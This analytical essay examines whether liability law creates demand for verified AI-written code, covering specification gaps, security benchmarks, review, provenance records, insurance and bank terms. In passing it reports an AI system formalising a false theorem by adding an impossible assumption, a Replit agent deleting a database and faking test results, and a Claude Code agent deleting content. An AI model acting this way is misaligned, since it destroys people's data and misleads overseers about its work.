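Many specialists think that as proofs have become easier to produce, the hard work has just moved from the proof to the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue this in *The proof is in the spec* on behalf of Runtime Verification, which sells verification and so has some commercial interest in the claim.

A proof about a model of a program may not apply to the program itself. In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude to describe how the database etcd implements Raft, a procedure for keeping several servers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the description from the original Raft paper, which passed every automatic check but had little to do with etcd. Descriptions by the leading AI models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real program.

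A model of code can be useful despite its gaps if its makers disclose them. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* reports a proof about Binder, the part of Linux through which Android apps communicate, and lists what the proof doesn't establish. The proof covers only a remodelled version of the code that unpacks incoming data.

Tolmach and Klaus also argue that a valid theorem may not express what anyone wanted. In one example, an AI system had to formalise the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. They cite another study in which 89.5% of an agent's formal statements passed Lean's checks but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

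One good reply to this objection is to use a slow but obviously correct program as the specification, as the essay on zlib suggests. For the heating controller, the reference program could sort 5, the requested temperature x, and 30, then return the middle number. A request for 20 gives 20, 45 gives 30, and 3 gives 5. An engineer can see that this is right without knowing any logic. The AI then has to prove that the fast version always gives the same answer. It can't prove this for the faulty function, which gives a different answer at x = 3, or for a function that always returns 5. But the reference program will be wrong too if 5 degrees in the hallway isn't enough to protect the pipes.

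Another response is to prove properties that nearly every program should have, such as never writing outside its memory. As with path traversal, one specification can serve thousands of products, which is why Anthropic and Theorem could cover so many libraries in a few weeks. But proving these properties doesn't show that a particular product does what it is meant to do.

A third option is to use public specifications. Many people read the standard for a compression format or an encryption method, so someone is more likely to notice a mistake in its formal version than in a firm's private specification. Competitors could also share the cost. An agent can still misread a public standard, as the swapped SSH keys show, but in that case independent software was available to test against because the standard was public.

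Examples can also help people check a specification. Lahiri proposes that users look at concrete cases instead of formulas, and Tolmach and Klaus recommend running the model and the real program on the same inputs to see whether the results agree. Both methods take little effort, but neither guarantees a faithful specification.

These replies answer the objection much better for shared components than for finished products. Compression, encryption and file formats have public standards or simple reference programs. Neither exists to define how one firm's heating controller should behave in a frost, so somebody at the firm has to decide.

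A firm may also get much of the benefit of formal verification without having a proof to show. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise part of the company's software and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. A firm that wants fewer liability claims can apply fixes like these and discard the formal model. Liability would then create demand for better code, but not for code that outsiders can check.

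### Which harms a proof can prevent

Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that engineers need to have a property before they can verify it. TLA+ is a language for describing how a system changes over time, and its main building blocks include "always" and "eventually". An engineer could write that the setpoint is always at least 5, or that whenever the flat is too cold, the boiler eventually starts. A boiler that starts after a week satisfies the second property, so to protect the pipes, the engineer has to include a clock in the model and set a deadline.

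The properties to be proved become harder to write down the more directly people interact with the software. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define precisely what the engine must do, but no formula describes a good seat. Liability law covers harm from both databases and interfaces. If a confusing screen leads a patient to take a double dose, the code may still have met its specification.

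Some easily stated properties guard against pure economic loss, which the EU directive doesn't cover. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a blockchain whose developers proved that every transaction the network accepts can pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025, and Category thinks AI agents could now do more than 95% of the work. If the property failed to hold, the resulting loss would be purely economic.

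The table matches some possible harms with properties that a proof could cover. The matches are inferences from the experiments and the directive's text.

| Harm | Property to prove | What could still go wrong | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A backup app returns damaged family photos | Decompressing a compressed file gives back the original | The disk fails, or an unproved part of the app has a bug | Yes |
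| A power cut while saving destroys a private diary | The stored data survives an interruption at any moment | The disk reports that it has saved data when it hasn't | Yes |
| An attacker takes over a heating controller and floods a flat | No message from outside causes a memory error | The attacker guesses the password or exploits a logic bug | Yes |
| Pipes freeze after a faulty update | The setpoint never falls below 5, and the boiler gets a signal in time | The sensor is in the wrong place, or the boiler breaks down | Yes |
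| A medical device gives a harmful dose | The dose never exceeds a stated maximum | The maximum is too high for this patient | Yes |
| A confusing screen leads a patient to take a double dose | None that captures "clear enough" | The patient misreads the screen | Yes, if the design is defective |
| A payment program charges the wrong amount | Every charge equals the amount the customer approved | The customer approved the wrong amount | No, because the loss is purely economic |

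Proofs are best suited to data, because the original and the copy are both inside the computer and a theorem can state that they match. But claims for private data will often be small. The largest claims will probably come from injuries and damaged homes, where a proof depends on assumptions about sensors, machines and people. A firm worried about such claims has good reason to prove that its code stays within a few hard limits, such as a maximum dose or a minimum temperature, and to spend the rest of its budget on testing the whole product.

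## Measurements of AI-written code, human review and origin records

A firm that doesn't buy a proof can still buy reviews and keep better origin records, and both usually cost less than a proof. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show AI models often write insecure code for security-sensitive tasks. The best AI reviewers find about three quarters of such flaws in published tests, for a few dollars or less per change. Origin records mostly help after something has gone wrong. Nearly all of this evidence concerns security, so it is a weaker guide to ordinary errors like the faulty setpoint.

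### A solver that finds the triggering input

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, gave seven AI models 500 programming tasks each. One task was to write a function in C that reads n whole numbers and stores them. All seven models tended to write a line like this:

```
buf = malloc(n * 4)
```

The line reserves memory for n numbers of four bytes each. Blain and Noiseux's tool, COBALT, checked such lines in three steps:

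1. It searched the program for risky patterns, such as a multiplication inside a request for memory.
2. It turned the risk into a question for an automatic solver called Z3. On a 32-bit processor, sizes start again from zero at 4,294,967,296. The question was whether any n makes n × 4 come out smaller than n.
3. If such an n existed, the solver returned it as a concrete example.

Here the solver can return n = 1,073,741,825. Four times that number is 4,294,967,300, four more than the limit, so the program reserves only four bytes. That is enough space for one number, but the program then tries to store more than a billion there.

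The tool flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. The rate ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o, and from 25% for cryptography tasks to 87% for integer arithmetic. The solver found a triggering input for 1,055 programs, or 30% of the total. The other flagged programs only matched a suspicious pattern. Blain and Noiseux tested seven of the flaws, and six caused a real fault.

Every prompt asked for security-critical code, so these rates don't apply to AI-written code in general. The models were already older or cheaper ones in April 2026. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company behind the tool, so they benefit if the problem looks large.

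An input that triggers the flaw is strong evidence of it, but only under the conditions given to the solver. On a 64-bit processor, the multiplication above gives the right answer and the program reserves enough memory. Many small devices still use 32-bit processors, so the flaw could matter in a heating controller if an outsider can choose n.

In a smaller experiment, six common analysis tools together caught only two of 90 flaws that the solver had confirmed. A clean report from such tools is therefore weak evidence that a program has no flaws of this kind.

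### Newer models

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each task described what the code should do without mentioning security, and hidden tests checked whether the program worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it. Depending on the model, between 73.6% and 91.3% of the programs worked. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of programs that both worked and resisted the attack, but that share was only 25.1%.

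The figure is low partly because Wu and colleagues chose tasks where the original code had contained a vulnerability, and favoured vulnerabilities that were hard to fix. The benchmark therefore can't show that AI writes less secure code than people do. Some of the researchers also work on Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which was tested and ranked in the middle.

Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's combined score from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained about 16 points each, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. When Blain and Noiseux tried something similar with older models, the share of flawed programs fell by just four points. For most of the recent models, this simple precaution seems worth taking, even though it leaves more than half of these difficult tasks insecure.

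The models' success also depended on the kind of flaw. Without the reminder, they succeeded on 34% of the tasks about memory errors but on fewer than 1% of those about exposing private information. Wu and colleagues suggest that a good programmer checks the bounds of a list without being asked, but that the code doesn't reveal the policy on who may see which data. This is another form of the specification gap. The models also did best on the type of flaw that is easiest to rule out with a proof.

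A firm's existing code also affects how safe an agent's new code is. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, had agents fill gaps in real C and C++ projects. Each task had two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was safe. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the target flaw 91% of the time when the other code was safe and 42% of the time when it wasn't. Across five agents, including the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average difference was 35 percentage points. One firm could therefore get much safer code than another from the same agent, so a model's benchmark score is weak evidence of how safe a particular firm's product is.

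Commercial tests also show slow progress. The scanning company Veracode tested 11 new models on 80 tasks for its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). Six wrote secure code for only 50% to 53% of the tasks, while the best, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. The average across more than 100 models and four years of tests is 56%, which Veracode describes as barely changed from an earlier 55%. By October, Claude and GPT-6 led a newer ranking, but Fadilpašić still described progress as slow in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (2026).

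### AI-written code in real projects

Flaws seem to be less common in code that people have published. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) used files collected in February 2024 from GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, whose comments credited an AI tool. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 12.1% of the 7,703 files that study analysed had at least one detectable weakness, with the highest rates in Python. The models are out of date, and a scanner misses many flaws. But the contrast with the 55.8% in *Broken by Default* suggests that the measured rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

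*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared code that was probably AI-written with human-written code from real projects, a comparison few studies have made. Changes involving AI were smaller but needed more modification later. Some of that later work presumably fixed defects, though programmers also modify code to add features.

*Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker from Georgia Tech SSLab, has so far traced only a few published vulnerabilities to AI. According to its method description, it starts with the change that fixed a vulnerability and finds the earlier change that introduced the faulty lines. If that earlier change carries an AI tool's label, the tracker uses an AI model to assess whether the change caused the vulnerability.

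Between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, this method found 78 cases among 46,831 security advisories. Only about 11,200 of the advisories (24%) had a fix to trace, so it is better to measure the 78 cases against that number, which gives 0.7%. The monthly count rose from six in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

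The true number is certainly higher. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao of Georgia Tech estimates it at five to ten times the detected count. Zhao cites OpenClaw, a program that AI seems to have largely written. It had more than 300 advisories, but Zhao could confirm AI's role in only about 20 because most of the traces were gone. Even ten times the detected count of 78 would be only about 7% of the traceable advisories. But many of these advisories probably concern code written before AI agents were common, since vulnerabilities can stay hidden for years.

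### What human reviewers catch

The best-known figure for human review dates from 1976. Michael Fagan of IBM reported that year that inspections found up to 80% of errors before testing began, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026). His inspections involved a trained moderator, written checklists and a meeting, and code could pass only after someone had confirmed the corrections.

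Review today is usually much lighter. A colleague reads the change on a screen, comments on individual lines and approves it, often within a day. In 2013, Anne Edmundson and colleagues had 30 developers review a small web application for security flaws, and none found all the known flaws. So Fagan's 80% is a poor guide to what a firm can expect from an ordinary review.

AI has increased the amount of code that needs review. Kamalı and colleagues cite studies in which AI assistants sped up individual coding tasks by more than 50%, but AI-generated contributions needed more rounds of review than human ones. Suppose an engineer has five hours a week to review 2,000 lines, or nine seconds per line. If AI doubles the code and the hours stay the same, the engineer has four and a half seconds per line.

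*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI research projects, human review and comments per thousand lines of code fell as signs of AI automation increased. Accounts that used automation to merge at least 300 changes in a quarter received far fewer comments for the same amount of code. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention because they don't show how long reviewers spent, and a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong may leave none.

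LeadDev's *You can’t verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code. The developers estimated that 42% of the code they commit (save to a project's history) involves AI, and expected this to reach 65% by 2027. Although 96% didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, only 48% said they always checked it before committing it.

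Sonar benefits from drawing attention to this gap. The figures are less alarming than they look, because few developers would fully trust a colleague's code either, and the 52% who don't always check include people who check most of the time. Still, a firm that depends on review to avoid liability can't assume that every required review takes place.

Reviewers may also believe a confident but wrong explanation. Christian Kästner of Carnegie Mellon University asked students to fix a security flaw with an AI agent. The agent proposed a convincing two-step confirmation that didn't work, and about 80% of the students lost marks for accepting it.

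### What AI reviewers catch

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on 265 code changes from nine widely used projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Nearly all the changes had introduced a vulnerability that the project discovered only later. The models could read the rest of the project's code but received no hint about the flaw, and they got credit only if they explained its cause.

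| Model | Flaws found | Estimated cost per review |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | $0.60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | $3.33 |

The projects had merged all of these changes, so whatever checks they made had missed the flaws. The test shows that an AI review can find many of the flaws that remain. It doesn't show that AI reviewers are better than people in general, because it leaves out all the flaws that people caught. AI reviewers are improving quickly. With the same settings, GPT-6 sol found 20 percentage points more of the flaws than GPT-5.6 sol.

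At these prices, AI review is a strong competitor to proof. In the example of the two million heating controllers, a €1m proof was not worth buying at any level of liability when a €0.1m review removed 70% of the harm. If the firm reviews 10,000 changes with Claude Opus 5.5, the model fees are about $4,400. An engineer earning €50 an hour who spends ten minutes on each report adds about €83,000, bringing the total to a little under €0.1m. (The number of changes and the engineer's time and pay are invented.) For security flaws in this kind of code, assuming that such a review removes 70% of the harm no longer looks optimistic, as long as engineers act on its findings.

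False alarms could easily raise the cost, but Yang and colleagues didn't measure them. An engineer also has to read past the first item in a report, because even with Grok 4.6, that item identified the target flaw in only about half of the tasks. An Anthropic system designed for security review increased Claude Opus 5.5's score by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, but it cost about ten times the typical amount and produced longer reports. OpenAI's equivalent reduced GPT-5.6 sol's score by 8.3 points, mainly because it often reported nothing.

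In 68% of the misses, the model identified the right file but gave the wrong explanation. An engineer who followed its advice might repair something harmless and leave the flaw in place. On average, the models found about half of the logic errors and nearly three quarters of the memory errors. Combined, the eight models missed 23 flaws.

Models can also find many of the flaws in their own code. When Blain and Noiseux asked models to review the security of their own flawed programs, the models spotted 79% of the flaws. Sun and colleagues found a rate of 70% with newer agents. A separate review step is therefore worthwhile even when the same model does it. Using a second model would probably help more, because different models miss different things.

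The results may be less impressive in daily use. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which human reviewers with AI help reported more minor problems but no more serious ones. A long list of minor problems may distract a reviewer from a flaw that could cause serious damage.

### How an origin record is made

A good provenance record for the heating controller's update would have four parts, each created at a different stage.

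Git, the most common system for storing code, saves each change as a commit, which records who made the change and when, along with a short message. Each commit also has a hash, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, so any later alteration produces a different hash. Some AI tools add a line to the message crediting the tool as co-author.

**The record of individual lines.** A label on a commit doesn't reveal which lines the AI wrote. Newer formats can. One is Agent Trace, which the coding-tool company Cursor proposed in early 2026. In simplified form, an entry for the faulty function might contain:

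```
file:          setpoint.c
lines:         3 to 3
written by:    AI, with the model's name and version
conversation:  link to the engineer's instructions
```

**The signed build record.** A build turns source code into the program that runs on the device. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of rules for documenting this step. At level 1, the firm has a record of how it built the program. At level 2, a hosted build service creates the record and signs it cryptographically, so outsiders can detect tampering. Level 3 adds protection against the build process forging its own record. The record contains the finished program's hash and normally identifies the commit the service started from.

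A tool generates the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of components, usually in the standard SPDX or CycloneDX format. The firm can compare the list with public databases of vulnerabilities. After a discovery like the buffer overflow in libexpat, it could find out within minutes which of its products contain the library. But if an AI agent copied 200 lines from libexpat into the firm's own code, the SBOM would have no entry for them.

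After a flood, an expert could calculate the hash of the program on the controller and find the matching build record. That record identifies the commit, and the line record identifies the model and its instructions. The build service issues the build record, but the details about the AI come from the firm's own tools. A signature shows who issued a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents were true.

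### Rules on disclosing AI help

Sun and colleagues name the Linux kernel as one of the large open-source projects that now have formal rules for AI-assisted contributions. Under the kernel's guidance, contributors should add an "Assisted-by" line that names the tool and the model version. Contributors use a separate "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code, and an AI agent may not add it. A person must add that line, review the code and take responsibility for it.

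Other projects have banned AI-generated contributions, including Gentoo, a version of Linux, in 2024 and QEMU, a program that emulates computers, in 2025. A ban gives contributors who use AI anyway a reason to hide it. The kernel's approach avoids this, but it still relies on contributors' honesty, since nobody can reliably recognise unlabelled AI-written code.

### Missing and misleading labels

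*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) covers more than 180 million code repositories and reports that agents accounted for over 320,000 labelled commits a month by April 2026. But many tools leave no label. In the data for December 2024, 92,276 projects contained a configuration file for GitHub Copilot, while fewer than 0.5% of commits showed any trace of it. Cursor's configuration files appeared in 28,909 projects, but no commits carried its label.

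The count also depends on where researchers look. For data up to October 2025, a search for Anthropic's address in the author field found 28,154 commits by Claude Code. When Khosravani and Mockus also searched the commit messages, they found 850,157, about 30 times as many. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), another large study, covers 29 tools, but it too includes only commits where a tool left an explicit trace.

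Even people who acknowledge using AI often leave it out of the formal record. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) examined 23,065 commits from student projects. Students who disclosed AI help did so in ordinary prose, and none of the commits had a co-author label. *Between the Commits* (2026) describes a dataset of 205 projects with recorded AI sessions, 57% of which had no commit attributed to AI.

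Labels can also overstate an agent's role. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) notes that a label is evidence that an agent took part in a commit but doesn't establish that the agent wrote the code. An engineer may have written the faulty line and asked the agent only for a test. A firm that wants someone else to share the blame could also add labels to code that its own staff wrote.

An agent's own account of its work may be unreliable. Navneet and Chandra (2025), in *Rethinking Autonomy*, describe an incident in which an AI agent from Replit reportedly deleted a company's database and produced false test results that hid what it had done. They conclude that logs need checking for truth and completeness. A log of the agent's commands, recorded by separate software as they run, is more trustworthy than a summary the agent writes afterwards.

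There is no comparable count of SBOMs because firms don't have to publish them. Some public code libraries display signed build records, but sellers of closed-source products can keep these private too.

### Which harms each method would prevent

Reviews can stop a faulty update before it ships, but records can do so only if someone or something acts on them. The table applies this distinction to the heating controller, and its entries are judgements based on how each method works.

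| Method | Harm it could prevent | Harm it would only help explain |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Pipes freeze because the specification ignores those in the outside wall, if the reviewer knows about heating | A flood from a subtle error that the reviewer approved |
| AI review | An attacker takes over the controller through a memory error | Almost none, unless the firm keeps the reports |
| AI-authorship record | A second flood from similar code by the same model, if the firm searches for it after the first | The first flood |
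| Signed build record | An attacker replaces the update on its way to customers, if the device rejects programs without a valid record | A flood from a faulty update that the firm built itself |
| SBOM | An attack through a known flaw in an old component, if the firm checks the list and updates | An attack through a flaw that nobody knew about |

The AI-authorship record does the least to prevent harm of the three kinds of record. A reviewer might use it to decide which lines to read more closely, but it helps little with that once AI writes most of the code. A firm that wants to avoid floods would do better to spend the money on a second AI review.

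Records can prevent more harm if the firm uses them quickly. Suppose the faulty update reaches 100,000 controllers on a Monday and the first pipes burst on Tuesday morning. With a complete record, the firm could identify the faulty line, find every version that contains it and send a correction that evening. Cold spells often last a week, so the correction would prevent most of the later floods, though the firm would still owe compensation for the first ones.

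## What insurers, vendors and buyers are doing now

Insurance policies, contracts and tenders so far show very little sign that liability is creating demand for verifiable code. Insurers have mostly reacted to AI by excluding it from ordinary policies, AI companies disclaim responsibility for defects in the code their tools write, and the few customers known to pay for proofs do so mainly because they fear theft.

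### Which policy would pay

A software firm usually needs more than one kind of insurance. General liability insurance, which includes product liability, pays for injuries and damaged property. Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance pays when a customer loses money because the firm's software or service failed. Cyber insurance mainly covers attacks and data breaches, including the firm's own costs. Wordings vary, but the typical division looks like this:

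| Loss | Claim under the directive? | Policy that would normally respond |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty update floods a private flat | Yes | General liability |
| The owner slips on the ice and breaks a wrist | Yes | General liability |
| A backup app destroys family photos | Yes | E&O or cyber, because many general liability policies exclude data |
| Accounting software costs a company €50,000 | No | E&O |

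The largest claims under the directive would therefore fall on general liability insurance. E&O and cyber policies usually exclude injury and physical damage, so they wouldn't cover these claims if the general liability insurer refused to pay.

### The new exclusions for generative AI

Many American insurers build their policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reported that ISO was filing new optional exclusions for generative AI, proposed to take effect on 1 January 2026. Insurers had asked for the exclusions, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

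Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of the three forms, all of which exclude harms arising out of generative AI. CG 40 47 excludes injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation). CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes injury and property damage from product liability cover, and the EU directive makes producers pay for these harms.

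An insurer could argue that the flood arose out of generative AI because a model wrote "if x < 0". The heating program isn't itself generative AI, but Independent Agent lists code among the things that generative AI creates, and American courts often read "arising out of" broadly. The firm could reply that the flood arose from its own decision to ship the update, and it is unclear who would win.

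In July 2026, the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the forms, but that nobody would know how widely they would use them until policies came up for renewal. In September, most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November, exclusions were spreading through both general liability and E&O policies.

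John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). *ISO Makes AI Excludable*, from the newsletter insuranceintel, predicts that AI claims will move to cyber, E&O and stand-alone AI policies. A claim for the flooded flat could move there only if those policies also began to cover physical damage.

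These are American forms, and a standard American policy normally doesn't cover lawsuits in European courts, so a firm that sells in the EU needs other cover, which may be worded differently. The exclusions are therefore evidence of how insurers react to AI, not of the directive's effects.

If European insurers adopted the exclusions too, this could increase demand for proofs more than a discount would. In the earlier model, a controller firm bore 20% of the harm without insurance and 4% with a policy whose premium didn't depend on its level of care. At 4%, the firm would only test its code. If the insurer withdrew the cover, the firm would again bear 20%, and a €0.2m proof would be worth buying. The firm would still choose human review over a €1m proof.

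An exclusion also gives the firm a reason not to record which code AI wrote, because a provenance record that traces the faulty line to a model could help the insurer refuse the claim. The firm can't safely lie about its use of AI when it applies for the policy, but it can choose a tool that doesn't label individual lines. This effect is an inference from the exclusion's wording, and nobody has measured it.

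### Specialist cover, and whether insurers reward proofs

The law firm Fenwick compares AI to cyber risk, which insurers first covered without meaning to, then excluded, and finally sold as a separate product. Some insurers already sell specialist AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that pays if an AI system performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. The policy might pay, for example, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links its cover to an audit against its own standard for AI agents.

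These insurers reward evidence, since a firm that fails the assessment may not get a policy. That evidence is mainly test results and checks on how the firm manages its AI. The policies cover AI systems, so a conventional heating program may not qualify. No insurer appears to advertise a lower premium or wider cover for a machine-checked proof or a provenance record.

One reason may be a lack of claims data. Suppose, for illustration, that one firm in 20 makes a claim each year, and an insurer suspects that proofs cut this to one in 50. Among 100 customers with verified code, it would expect two claims a year instead of five. But even if proofs made no difference, there would be a 12% chance of two claims or fewer, so one year with few claims would be weak evidence that proofs work. Until it has more data, the insurer would have to rely on engineers' judgement.

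Checking code and insuring it are most closely linked in smart contracts. The audit firm Sherlock has offered to cover part of the loss if a contract it audited turns out to have a flaw. In March 2023, an attacker took almost $200 million from the lending service Euler through a flaw that a Sherlock review had missed, and Sherlock accepted a claim of $4.5 million. An auditor with its own money at risk has a strong reason to check carefully, whichever method it uses. But the EU directive does not cover purely economic losses like this one, so it would not have created this market.

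### What AI coding tools promise their customers

Under the business terms in force in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub did not warrant that their tools' output would be correct, and they made the customer responsible for checking it. They generally capped their liability at what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months.

They did accept one large risk by promising, under certain conditions, to defend business customers against third-party claims that the generated code infringed copyright, and to pay the damages. GitHub, for example, required customers to use a filter that blocks suggestions matching public code. None of the three made a similar promise about defects.

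Suppose the controller firm pays €30,000 a year for its coding tool. If the agent copies another company's code, the AI company may have to pay for the whole dispute. If the agent writes a faulty limit that causes €2m of flood damage, the firm can recover at most €30,000 under the contract, and probably nothing, because the AI company never promised that the limit would be right. The contract doesn't affect the flat owners' rights, because the directive bans terms that exclude liability to injured people.

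The software company Qameta expects that AI providers will never accept liability for defects. Its *We Will Be Driving Autonomously Long Before Any AI Provider Is Liable* argues that the provider has no influence over what the customer wants, how the customer designs the system or how the system runs, and that the possible losses are unlimited. Its example is a Claude Code agent that deleted two and a half years of a learning platform's content. The directive would not cover that loss either, because the data belonged to a business.

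This is a good argument against a general promise that generated code is free of defects. It is much weaker against a narrow promise. An AI company could guarantee that a function meets a specification the customer has approved, attach the proof and cap the payment. It would then not have to know how the customer uses the function. The copyright protection shows that AI companies will accept a risk when they think they can control it, and GitHub's filter suggests how a guarantee could depend on an automatic check. (GitHub had the filter before it offered the protection, so the legal risk can't be the only reason for building it.)

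### JPMorgan and its customers' AI agents

American banks show how a company can deal with unreliable AI without asking anyone for better software. JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), last updated on 18 March, has a section on other companies' AI agents that customers allow into their accounts.

The bank treats an agent's instructions as if the customer had given them personally, and it has no duty to investigate whether they are valid. Customers have to monitor the agent and are responsible if it misinterprets their instructions, does something unintended or "exceeds the authority you gave it". If a customer asks an agent to pay a $120 bill and it sends $1,200, the customer bears the loss under these terms.

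The EU directive would not help in such a case, because it doesn't cover lost money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. A European victim would have to rely on contract, fault-based liability or the rules on payments.

American customers may have more protection than JPMorgan's terms suggest. Federal law limits what consumers can lose through unauthorised electronic transfers, and a bank can't remove that protection by contract. But if a consumer gives someone else the means to access an account, the law generally treats that person's transfers as authorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop them. This may explain why JPMorgan requires customers to keep evidence that they withdrew an agent's permission. How these rules apply to AI agents is uncertain, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect lawsuits.

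In October, JPMorgan began blocking outside agents that log in with customers' passwords (Hong, *'You don't want rogue agents'*, 2026). Wells Fargo told customers in November that they were responsible for their agents' behaviour (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026). Citi and Bank of America gave similar warnings (Hindustan Times, *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, 2026). California is now examining whether such terms unfairly shift losses to customers (PYMNTS, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026).

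None of these measures requires an agent's developer to prove anything. The German bank Scalable Capital chose a technical limit instead. Hong reports that the bank's customers can connect ChatGPT or Claude to their investment accounts but must approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. Like the mechanical frost thermostat, such a limit works no matter how badly the model behaves.

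Meta's agent Muse can read customers' financial accounts. Meta and the software company Sierra are developing a standard that would let an agent identify itself and show that it has the customer's permission. If banks adopt it, the dispute over who bears the losses will have created some demand for machine-readable records. Those records would show who authorised an action, but not whether the agent's code is sound.

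### What buyers ask for

Large buyers can demand evidence about software regardless of liability law. Business customers often ask for a security certificate such as ISO 27001 or an auditor's report, both of which mainly cover how the supplier works. From 2022, the US government required its software suppliers to sign a statement that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026, the White House withdrew even this general requirement and let each agency decide what to ask for.

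Outside a few fields, such as high-security smartcards, no large buyer appears to require a machine-checked proof. *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026), by the security auditor Least Authority, describes formal methods as increasingly used in audits. Least Authority sells audits, so it has an interest in this trend. It attributes the trend to AI tools getting better at formal verification, which suggests that the cause is cheaper proofs rather than greater fear of liability.

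A housing company that buys 10,000 heating controllers would be a plausible first customer for proofs. It owns the pipes, but as a company it can't claim for them under the directive, so it has to protect itself through the contract. It could require the following from the seller:

1. a proof that the setpoint stays between 5 and 30 degrees, in a form that the buyer's own proof checker accepts;
2. a list of everything the proof assumes;
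3. a signed build record that links the proof to the program on the device;
4. a new proof, or a check of the old one, for each update.

Before a company asks for verified code, its engineers would have to decide which properties matter. The company has the most reason to ask where the directive doesn't protect it. The directive does protect households, but a household buys one controller and can't negotiate.

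No published survey seems to show how software firms are preparing for the liability directive. The nearest evidence is a Linux Foundation survey from early 2025 on the Cyber Resilience Act, in which 62% of respondents, mostly from the open-source community, knew little or nothing about that law. Firms that haven't heard of a law can't be buying proofs of correctness in response to it, though awareness has presumably grown since the survey.

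### Who is investing in verification, and why

Investors are more enthusiastic than insurers. Three companies that raised money in 2026 show what the market expects:

| Company | Raised in 2026 | What it sells | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| &Truth | $70 million | Tools that check code in many languages and produce proofs | Software users should not have to trust a company's word |
| Pramaana Labs | $27 million | Proofs that an AI model's answers follow the rules of a field | Mistakes are expensive in regulated work |
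| Sequent | $2.2 million | Proofs that software follows its safety rules | A past theft, and attackers who use AI |

&Truth's founders include Clark Barrett of Stanford and Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore (TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*). *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* (Kim, 2026) reports that the company expects AI to make verification at least 100 times faster and its own technology to add another factor of 100. Together, these gains would cut seL4's 20 person-years of verification to about three and a half hours. The announcement included no benchmark results for either figure and did not name the investors, so their reasons for investing are unknown.

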